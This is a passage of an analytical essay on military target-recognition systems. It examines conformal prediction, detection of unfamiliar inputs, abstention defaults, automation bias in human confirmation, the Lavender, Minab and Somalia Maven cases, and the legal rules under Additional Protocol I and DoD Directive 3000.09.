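If q is 0.90, the set contains every class that scores 0.10 or more. The object in the earlier softmax example scored 0.86 for missile, 0.12 for fighter and 0.03 for helicopter, so its set would be missile and fighter. A weapon could abstain whenever the set contains classes that require different actions.

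The procedure guarantees that the set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the network, provided that the new object comes from the same source as the 500 examples. The new object's number from step 2 is then equally likely to take any of the 501 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%. With a poor network, the procedure maintains the guarantee by producing sets too large to be useful.

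The 90% is an average over all objects. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that it could consist of 92% for a large group of patients and 62% for a small one. In their tests on skin images, the average was on target, but the sets contained the right answer too often for common moles and not often enough for melanoma. The problem is worse in air defence. With 4,000 friends for every enemy, a system that put only "friendly" in every set would be right 99.98% of the time and miss every attack.

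Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but they need at least 1/α − 1 examples of the class, or 99 hostile examples for a 99% guarantee. With fewer than that, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and every set must include "hostile".

The guarantee also does not apply specifically to single-class sets, the ones a crew would most like to act on. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two classes and a 90% target. A system could meet the target if 80% of its sets were single-class and correct, 10% were single-class and wrong, and 10% contained both classes. It could also meet the target if 90% of its sets contained both classes and 10% were single-class and wrong, so that all its single-class sets were wrong. A rule that allows fire when the set contains only "hostile" therefore cannot rely on the 90% guarantee. For decisions based on single-class sets, Mehrtens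 and colleagues recommend selective classification.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because new objects then come from a different source than the calibration data. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested on tissue images from two hospitals outside the training set, coverage fell below the promised level. The guarantee also failed when only the class proportions changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

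Even a valid guarantee can hide failure on new cases, as Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) explain in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. For example, a network that has memorised 90% of the objects it encounters can meet a 90% target while failing on all the others. They train a second model on a small set of labelled examples from the new conditions to predict where the original will go wrong. If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can also restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new mix, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026).

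Separate calibration for each condition works if the system can identify which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues used a related method to keep a road-scene detector's misses below 20%. A single threshold for all weather failed in fog, where the detector missed 25.1% of objects. Separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But software that classified the weather from the camera image could not identify fog.

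### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

None of these methods helps with an object that belongs to no listed class. The weather balloon in the softmax example had the same scores as the missile, so it would also get the set "missile and fighter", even though no set of listed classes would be correct. A system needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, and four kinds are common.

The simplest uses the highest softmax score and rejects the input if that score is low. It cannot catch the balloon, which scores 0.86.

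Energy, in the form that treats a low value as unfamiliar, uses the size of the raw outputs z as well as the differences between them:

$$E = T\,\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

With T = 1, the missile in that example has an energy of 4.15 and the balloon has an energy of −0.85, so a threshold between those values separates them. But energy fails if an unfamiliar object produces large raw outputs. When the toy classifier of echo brightness received an echo four times brighter than any in its training data, its raw output for "missile" was 15. That echo's energy is also about 15, while no echo in the training range exceeds about 3, so energy wrongly ranks it as more familiar than any echo in that range.

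A feature-distance check rejects an object if the network's internal representation of it is too far from those of the training examples. An ensemble of separately trained networks rejects an object if their combined answer is too uncertain, for instance because they disagree.

*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) compared three of these on a small set of road scenes. It used AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar pixel as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Energy scored 0.817, a measure of feature geometry 0.828 and the ensemble 0.812. A combination of energy and geometry scored 0.854. However, the ensemble did better when the detector had to catch nearly every unfamiliar pixel, as a weapon's detector would, so a buyer who ranked detectors by AUROC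 alone could choose the wrong one.

Results on radar images are more sobering. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), a team from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles with heavy noise added. They then flagged images by feature distance, using a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. These are the results for the most accurate of the four networks they examined closely.

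| Test images | Share flagged | Correct when flagged | Correct when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.6% | 74.4% | 96.4% |
| Simulated, without noise | 90.6% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Real, from similar angles | 32.1% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 95.6% | 79.8% | 100% (five images) |
| Photographs of household-sized objects | 100% | No correct class | None |
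| Random noise | 100% | No correct class | None |

The flag is somewhat informative, since the network was less accurate on flagged images in every row where accuracy can be measured. But a rule that referred every flagged image would send a person nine-tenths of the noise-free simulated images, even though the network classified 93% of those correctly. Another network had the opposite problem, leaving 14 of the steep-angle images unflagged and misclassifying nine of them. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the flag cannot substitute for accuracy. They tested one detector and included no unlisted vehicles, the case that matters most for fratricide.

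### Why similar objects are the hardest

A network learns only the features that help it separate the classes in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in training had required it to learn how a dog differs from a cat, so its internal representations of the two overlapped. A feature-distance check separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

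A network that has learned to tell enemy tanks from trucks has difficulty rejecting an allied tank that is not among its training classes, because that tank has the features that distinguish tanks from trucks and perhaps none that the network associates with anything else. A fishing boat would be much easier to reject. Detectors for unfamiliar objects therefore work worst on the objects most likely to cause fratricide.

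Larger networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, checks based on the raw outputs, including maximum softmax and energy, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Ensembles have this problem too, because they measure uncertainty about which listed class is right, and with more training data their members agree more, even on objects from no listed class. Li and colleagues also trained an idealised detector on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real user would have. On a hard test with similar classes, it still had an error of over 5% with the largest network, because the features lacked some of the needed information.

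Training on examples of unfamiliar objects helps unevenly. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) refined this technique in *AOE*. On one standard set of photographs, their version lowered the acceptance rate for unfamiliar images by 9.11 percentage points when the classes were distant from the familiar ones, but by only 0.64 points when they were similar. On two other sets, the gains were about equal, at 2 to 2.5 points. Li and colleagues found that the ordinary technique cut accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% in changed conditions. A network trained to give low confidence to odd-looking images may also give low confidence to a known tank in fog.

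An "other" class can also fail to catch unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then put bottles and cans in the "other" class but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. An armed force that knows which allied vehicles it will meet should therefore give them classes of their own instead of relying on a detector to reject them.

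Testers can measure the remaining danger by leaving one vehicle type at a time out of training and checking whether the system rejects it. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (2026) uses a similar test with photographs of aircraft, in which a network learns 90 of 102 types and has to reject the other 12. Testing a detector only on photographs of furniture does not show whether it can reject an unfamiliar vehicle that resembles the ones it knows.

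Some grounds for abstention don't depend on the network's output. A radar's viewing angle is always known, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the angles in the training library and deferring to an analyst when the gap is large for a candidate class. In Shaya's experiments, the network misidentified vehicles with missing angles as a fully covered type in 26% of cases at a gap of 15°, 69% at 30° and 90% at 45°. Shaya did not test the proposed rule. If the software checks only the class that the network predicts, it will find full coverage and let most of these mistakes through. It has to check every type that could plausibly be present, but then a gap in the training images for a single allied vehicle type may send every image from that angle to an analyst.

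The same approach suits equipment faults. If the Gettysburg's software had detected that IFF was failing, it could have stopped treating a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile, regardless of any classifier's confidence. These checks are crude, but an inspector can read them and an operator can understand why the system abstained.

### What happens after abstention

An abstention is safe only if the action that follows it is safe, and no single default suits every threat.

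| Default | Where it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The object threatens nobody soon, or friends greatly outnumber enemies | A real attack gets through |
| Seek another sensor | Time remains, and the second source has different faults | Both sensors share the error |
| Refer to a person | The person has time and information that the system lacks | The person is busy, out of contact or looking at the same display |
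| Defend without firing | The crew can move, take shelter or switch off a radar | The measure leaves others unprotected |
| Fire | A missed threat would cost far more than a mistaken shot | Fratricide or civilian deaths |

Holding fire should be the default when friendly forces control the air and waiting endangers nobody, as in the Black Hawk case. The next best choice is to check another sensor, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first, which may not have been true of the Patriot radars near Karbala.

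Defensive measures that harm nobody get too little attention in discussions of whether to fire. For example, a battery crew that suspects an anti-radiation missile is approaching can stop transmitting for a while. This can reduce the danger without requiring the crew to decide what the object is. But the battery cannot watch for ballistic missiles during that time, and some anti-radiation missiles can continue towards the last known position.

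Firing at a track that the system could not classify treats "unknown" as "hostile", as the standing order on Iranian tracks encouraged the Vincennes's crew to do. If wrongly firing is 10 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, this default makes sense only if other evidence puts the probability that the track is hostile above 91%. If wrongly holding fire is 100 times as bad as wrongly firing, it could make sense at 1%.

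The rules also need a default for when nobody answers a referral. Iran's rule was to hold fire, but the launcher that shot down Flight 752 was still able to fire without an answer. If the default is to hold fire, the software should require an extra deliberate step before it launches a missile, and the unit should practise with its communication line cut.

### When an opponent provokes abstention

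An enemy who knows that a system abstains on unfamiliar objects can hang odd panels on tanks or fit drones with reflectors that produce strange radar echoes. If an officer needs 30 seconds to review each referral, 20 such drones can delay the review of a real missile behind them by ten minutes. A fast weapon can hit during the delay even without a disguise. On this view, a system that always answers would at least fire at the attackers, while abstention gives the enemy an easy way to disable the defence.

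The argument is sound against a system that can only respond to doubt by waiting for a person. But a system forced to answer would be no better at recognising the odd objects. It would fire scarce missiles at some of the decoys and perhaps let a disguised attacker through as a civilian. The enemy may not even need to provoke abstention. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods of estimating confidence often fail on inputs that an attacker has altered, and an attacker who could do this would prefer a confident wrong answer to an abstention.

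Better queueing removes part of the weakness. The software can show the officer the track with the least time left first, and stop referring tracks that the officer cannot reach in time. With the error weights used above, it would hold fire on any unreferred track below 0.91 and fire on the others. A sudden rise in abstentions is also a warning that the enemy or the conditions have changed, and a commander can respond by adding officers or moving aircraft out of the area.

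These measures do not fully answer the objection. A real threat to which the system assigns a probability of 0.8 would get through when the queue is crowded, although an officer with time to look might have stopped it. The enemy's trick would have worked, but the result would be a missed threat instead of a dead friend. A commander who finds that result unacceptable can lower the firing threshold for that threat and accept more mistaken shots. This is more open than abolishing abstention because it shows how many friends the commander is prepared to risk.

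## Making human confirmation an independent check

Many rules for automated weapons require human confirmation, meaning a person must approve an identification or an engagement before anyone releases a weapon. A system that abstains in doubtful cases also relies on a person to settle them. The more often that person repeats the machine's mistakes, the less protection the check gives.

### How many errors a second check removes

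Suppose a machine wrongly calls 1 friend in 1,000 hostile, and a person who examines those errors independently approves 5% of them. The chance that a friend gets through both checks is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. Now suppose the person simply accepts the machine's answer 90% of the time and examines only the other 10% of cases. The person then approves 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the errors, and about 1 friend in 1,100 gets through. In general,

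$$P = m\,[a + (1-a)\,e]$$

where m is the machine's error rate on friends, a is the share of answers the person accepts without examining them, and e is the share of errors the person approves after a real examination.

The last column of the table assumes that there are 4,000 friends for every enemy, as in Iraq in 2003, and that both the machine and the person recognise every enemy.

| Answers accepted unexamined | Friends approved as hostile | Approved targets that are enemies |
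|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 83% |
| 10% | 1 in 6,900 | 63% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,900 | 32% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 | 22% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |

Accepting one answer in ten without examining it nearly triples the number of friends who get through the check. Better judgement can't make up for this. If training cut e from 5% to 1%, a person who examined every case would let through only 1 friend in 100,000, but one who accepted 90% of answers unexamined would still let through about 1 in 1,100.

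Even a person who examines every case carefully may not be an independent check. The friends that fool a machine are unusual, and a jet that the software takes for a missile may also look like one to an officer reading the same display. If the officer approves 60% of the cases that fooled the machine, about 1 friend in 1,700 is wrongly confirmed as a target, even if the officer would misjudge only 5% of ordinary friends. Anyone who claims a figure for e should therefore have measured it on the machine's mistakes.

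### Why monitors miss the moment

After the Patriot shootdowns, the general commanding Fort Bliss asked the Army Research Laboratory how to get crews to be vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

People find it very hard to keep a close watch for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and Hawley, who led the laboratory's review, considers it unrealistic to expect this of them. When software has been doing the work, they are also slower to notice a problem and to take over. The minute of panic is partly the crew's scramble to work out what is flying where, which they need to know before they can judge whether the machine is wrong. Over months, they also lose skills they rarely use.

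Operators of an accurate system learn to approve its labels without checking them. If 99 of every 100 hostile labels are right and an officer sees ten a day, approving all of them produces one mistake every ten days on average, and the officer may never hear about it. Checking takes effort every time and usually confirms what the screen already showed.

When Hawley wrote in 2017, American air defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" for roughly 20 years. He says that nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and that developers and users would declare it met when there was little more than a "warm body" at the console.

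### Patriot and Aegis compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the clearest comparison of how organisations shape this behaviour. It points out that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have very similar automatic functions. Both let operators identify tracks by hand or leave it to the software, and both can fire with or without a person's approval.

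The Army and the Navy used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build in automation bias or train against it, but that neither approach rules out accidents. They treat the Vincennes incident as a case of bias against the machine. In their account, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft and the crew failed to take this in. They are right about the climb, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

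The comparison can't establish which service's approach is safer, because it covers a handful of accidents in different kinds of war. The Navy's manual was also less cautious than it first seems. Under the manual, crews who received no correct IFF reply were to send aircraft to the contact, or assume it was an enemy if time was short. A sailor could therefore distrust the equipment and still fire because of a missing reply. The Navy's preference for human judgement was of little use to the crew of the Gettysburg in December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, because they did not know that their IFF had failed.

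### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. They examined how people's knowledge of AI affected their willingness to rely on advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also affected their reliance on advice.

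The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often a trained crew would approve a wrong label. The pattern of results is more useful, because it suggests that a short familiarisation course could make recruits worse at checking a machine by replacing their caution with trust before they have learned where the machine fails.

Broader training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, advice from a language model on six medical cases. One group received sound advice on all six and averaged about 85% diagnostic accuracy. The other group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged about 73%. The trial was small, but the doctors were experts working in their own field, and they did not have to decide while a missile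 approached.

Showing the machine's confidence is a partial remedy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions, while explanations of individual predictions did not noticeably help. Better judgment about when to trust the model was not enough to improve people's decisions, and they suggested that improvement may depend on whether people know something the model doesn't. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a reliable difference. Combinations did better where the people alone had outperformed the AI.

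These experiments agree that a person adds most by bringing knowledge that is independent of the machine, which a better description of the machine's reasoning does not supply. This matters for air defence, although few of the experiments resemble it. Displaying a confidence score can even do harm if nobody has corrected it for the base rate and the officer takes it at face value.

### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

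Ground targeting usually allows more time than air defence, so human confirmation ought to work better there. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army had approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

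The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

These accounts conflict over what the system was. They conflict less over the checking, because officers can skip an independent examination that their army requires. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't test their story. The army could respond by publishing how long reviews took and how often reviewers rejected a target.

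If the officers are right, what they checked was a bigger problem than how little time they spent. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people means about 3,700 mistakes. Confirming that a target is male would catch only the mistakes that involved women. A policeman, or a man using a phone that once belonged to a militant, would be confirmed as a target even if the check took 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

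### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156, including 120 children (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), to at least 175 (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

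The accounts largely agree that American targeting data were out of date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises American newspaper reports, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. Just Security writes that officers at US Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from the old data without checking that they were current.

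It is less clear whether AI contributed. No public evidence suggests that software invented the target. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar account from unnamed sources, who said that people had probably put the base on a target list compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

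By then Maven did much more than recognize images. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined radar, satellite and other data into one picture of the battlefield and proposed which unit should strike a target and how, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited Bloomberg as the source of a claim that Maven had recommended the school site. This second-hand claim deserves little weight by itself, but it is compatible with the March accounts, since software that uses an outdated target list can be expected to recommend what is on it.

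There is better evidence that people expected the software to catch the error. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays American reports that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) also traces the finding to officials involved in the review. The Pentagon had still not released it in late November, according to O'Connor.

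If those reports are accurate, Minab was what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no warning. The Patriot crew that approved firing on the Tornado made the opposite error by following a wrong indication. Omission is harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a question. The staff at Minab seem to have relied on the software for a check that, according to its maker, nobody had assigned to it.

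The March and September reports therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. People let the data go stale, and reliance on Maven may partly explain why nobody noticed before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school, but that is true only if somebody has set up the software to make such a search.

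Haste is a weak excuse here. The target was a fixed building, and Albergotti reports that people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Noticing that a photograph was seven years old would have taken seconds. A procedure called target vetting existed for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it was optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

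General David Petraeus, a retired commander of American forces in the region, believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but having a person decide made no difference, because that person presumably saw a record that still described the school as part of a military base.

### Maven in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether AI-assisted targeting makes such errors more common. Shabibi (2026) investigated this in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, by comparing civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except deaths per strike, which is calculated from them.

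| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 come from the larger number of strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from about 9 in 64 to just over 30 in 153, is small enough to be due to chance.

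Maven may still have caused part of the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But shortly before it was introduced, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a rule that required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate these causes. Comparing Somalia with a country where the rules were loosened but Maven was not introduced would be more informative, and a list of the strikes that used Maven would be better still.

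Shabibi therefore claims only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. That claim is fair, and it should worry officials who promise greater precision, but the same data can't prove that Maven increased harm.

One case in the study does show why human confirmation is needed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If he is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to establish who was in it.

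### What makes confirmation real

The person confirming a target needs evidence that the machine did not use, or at least evidence that does not share the machine's faults. For an air defence crew, this could be a flight plan, another unit's IFF reply or a voice call to returning aircraft. For a building, it could be a recent photograph or a business listing. The rules should specify the source in advance and require the officer to record what it showed, not just "confirmed by operator". An officer who has only the machine's display can still catch a slip, but should not be counted as a second check in risk calculations.

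It also helps if the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the machine's label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs of this kind, which make people think before they accept advice, reduced over-reliance compared with adding explanations. People liked the most effective designs least, so a military that chooses its displays based on operators' preferences may choose badly. Reviewers may not have time for this step when they have a minute or less to act, but they do when the target is fixed.

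Planners should work out how long the check takes and set the time limit accordingly. If an officer needs three minutes to compare a target with a recent image, one officer can confirm 20 an hour. A commander who wants 100 an hour needs five officers. Otherwise the commander should accept fewer targets or admit that most of them will go unchecked. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that the time available to review targets in Iran was exceedingly small, but in a planned campaign the attacker largely chooses how much time to allow.

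The reviewer has to know which equipment is working. A warning that IFF is down should appear beside the track, where the officer is already looking. The age of the data should be just as visible. A target record could show the date of its newest image in large type, and the software could block a target from being forwarded if that image is older than a limit set by the commander. Such a limit requires no AI and might have stopped the Minab strike.

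Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target and no reason to fear using it. Feldstein says that forces currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. In a unit that counts targets, refusing one lowers the count, and an officer who approves a bad one may never learn of the mistake. A refusal should therefore stop the strike unless someone senior overrules it in writing.

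A low refusal rate is a useful warning sign. If sample checks show that 10% of a system's hostile labels are wrong and its reviewers refuse 1%, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. If a unit has approved 1,000 targets in a row, either the system is extraordinarily accurate or the reviewers aren't providing a real check. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Without those later checks, nobody can calculate the system's error rate or the share of errors that reviewers catch.

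Finally, crews need practice on cases where the machine is wrong. Hawley wants them to build trust gradually, by learning from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs more scrutiny. Drills in which the label is always right teach crews to trust it every time. Trainers can mix recorded tracks with wrong labels into ordinary exercises, unannounced, and count how many the crew approves. Catching 59 independent errors in a row is evidence, at 95% confidence, that a crew approves fewer than 5% of similar errors. Hawley cautions that simulators train people poorly for extreme situations, so crews will probably approve more wrong labels in those situations than in a calm classroom.

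### When a person makes the result worse

A serious objection to independent human confirmation is that if the person is less accurate than the machine, giving that person the last word can add errors as well as remove them. People misread accurate data, as the crew of the Vincennes did with the airliner's altitude, and they make terrible mistakes without any AI. Crootof cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there on misidentified people that killed ten civilians. Lewis says that civilian deaths have often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

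A reviewer also refuses some real threats. Patriots engaged nine missiles and two friendly jets in 2003. A reviewer who refused 95% of false targets and 5% of real ones would, on average, have prevented 1.9 of the two shootdowns and let through 0.45 missiles. With 90 missiles and the same two jets, that reviewer would have prevented the same number of shootdowns but let through 4.5 missiles. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what the missiles carry and where they would land.

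Saturation attacks make this tradeoff worse because many missiles arrive at once and a reviewer has no time to look at most of them. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the automation too little can hold it back when it is needed.

Human error is a weak objection to human confirmation, because it still supports having a second check of some kind. That check does not have to be a person. On the Vincennes, software that announced "track is climbing" whenever someone reported a descent would have been a good check on the crew. At Minab, an automatic comparison with public maps might have flagged the school for a person to examine. The two checks should fail for different reasons, and a second machine trained on the same images may be no more independent than a tired officer.

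The objection that human review is too slow is sound, and faster reviewers will not resolve it. When a dozen ballistic missiles are a minute away, someone must already have decided which threats the system may engage automatically, in what area and for how long. That earlier decision can still be a real check if the person making it knows where friendly aircraft are and can keep them out of the area.

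## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

When attacks come too fast for anyone to review each target, people have to exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they decide whether to approve the system, what it may fire at and in which conditions, and when to withdraw that permission. International law covers part of this and national policy covers some more, but neither gives a commander much help once the equipment begins to fail during a war.

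### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 36 | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances |
| 50 | If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one |
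| 52 | If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is helping military action, the attacker must presume that it is not |
| 57 | Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not |

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, including Britain, Canada, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Israel, whose forces fired in nearly all the incidents described so far, have not. Customary law, which binds states that have not joined a treaty, also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but states disagree about whether it requires them to presume civilian status in case of doubt. The Pentagon long denied that it did. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless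 the available information indicates that they are military. Britain declared on ratifying the Protocol that Article 50's presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after checking, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

These rules protect civilians, so an armed force that mistakenly shoots down its own jet has not broken Article 50 or 52. Preventing fratricide therefore depends on national policy and the rules of engagement.

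The Protocol is also hard to apply to air defence. Article 49 confines most of these duties to fighting that may affect civilians on land. A separate paragraph of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths in operations at sea or in the air. Article 52 presumes non-military use only for objects that are normally civilian, but a crew looking at a radar track usually doesn't know whether the object is normally civilian.

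Article 36 lets each state choose how to review a new weapon and doesn't require it to publish the result. Lawyers can judge a recogniser's effects only from test results, so an approval should name the conditions the tests covered. If nobody has tested the recogniser in snow, the lawyers have no basis for finding its use in snow lawful.

### Whether to set a confidence level

None of these articles gives a percentage. In the Galić case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe that the target was military, given the information available at the time. Armed forces use phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty".

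There is a good argument for replacing phrases such as "near certainty" with a number. One officer may take the phrase to mean 90% and another 99.9%. Over 1,000 strikes at exactly those levels, the first would make about 100 mistakes and the second about one. Testers can check a system against a number, and investigators can later establish whether a crew met it. Software that recommends when to fire contains a threshold in any case.

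However, a threshold is useful only if the probability it applies to is accurate. When enemies are rare, a raw score of 0.95 can correspond to a 0.5% chance that the object is hostile, so a legal limit of 95% applied to raw scores would permit some shots at objects that are almost certainly not hostile. A fixed limit also ignores the duty to look further. Suppose two officers each have a properly corrected probability of 96%. One could settle the matter with a 20-second radio call, while the other has a missile arriving in 20 seconds. Article 57 requires more of the first officer, but both would meet the threshold. Crews might also come to see the number as permission to fire.

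These objections mean that a probability figure cannot be the only test, but it could still serve as a minimum. A national rule could forbid firing below a given probability and keep the full duty to verify above it. The rule would have to apply only in tested conditions and set a separate figure for each type of threat. An international figure seems much less practical, because states would have to share their test data before anyone could tell whether 95% meant the same thing for two different systems.

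### US Directive 3000.09

American forces approve autonomous weapons under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012. It originally defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by FAS, an American science policy group. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

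Designers of both kinds must make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has no clear definition. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term that does not require a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official nevertheless told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but this misdescribes the text. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, described the directive more accurately in 2023, saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

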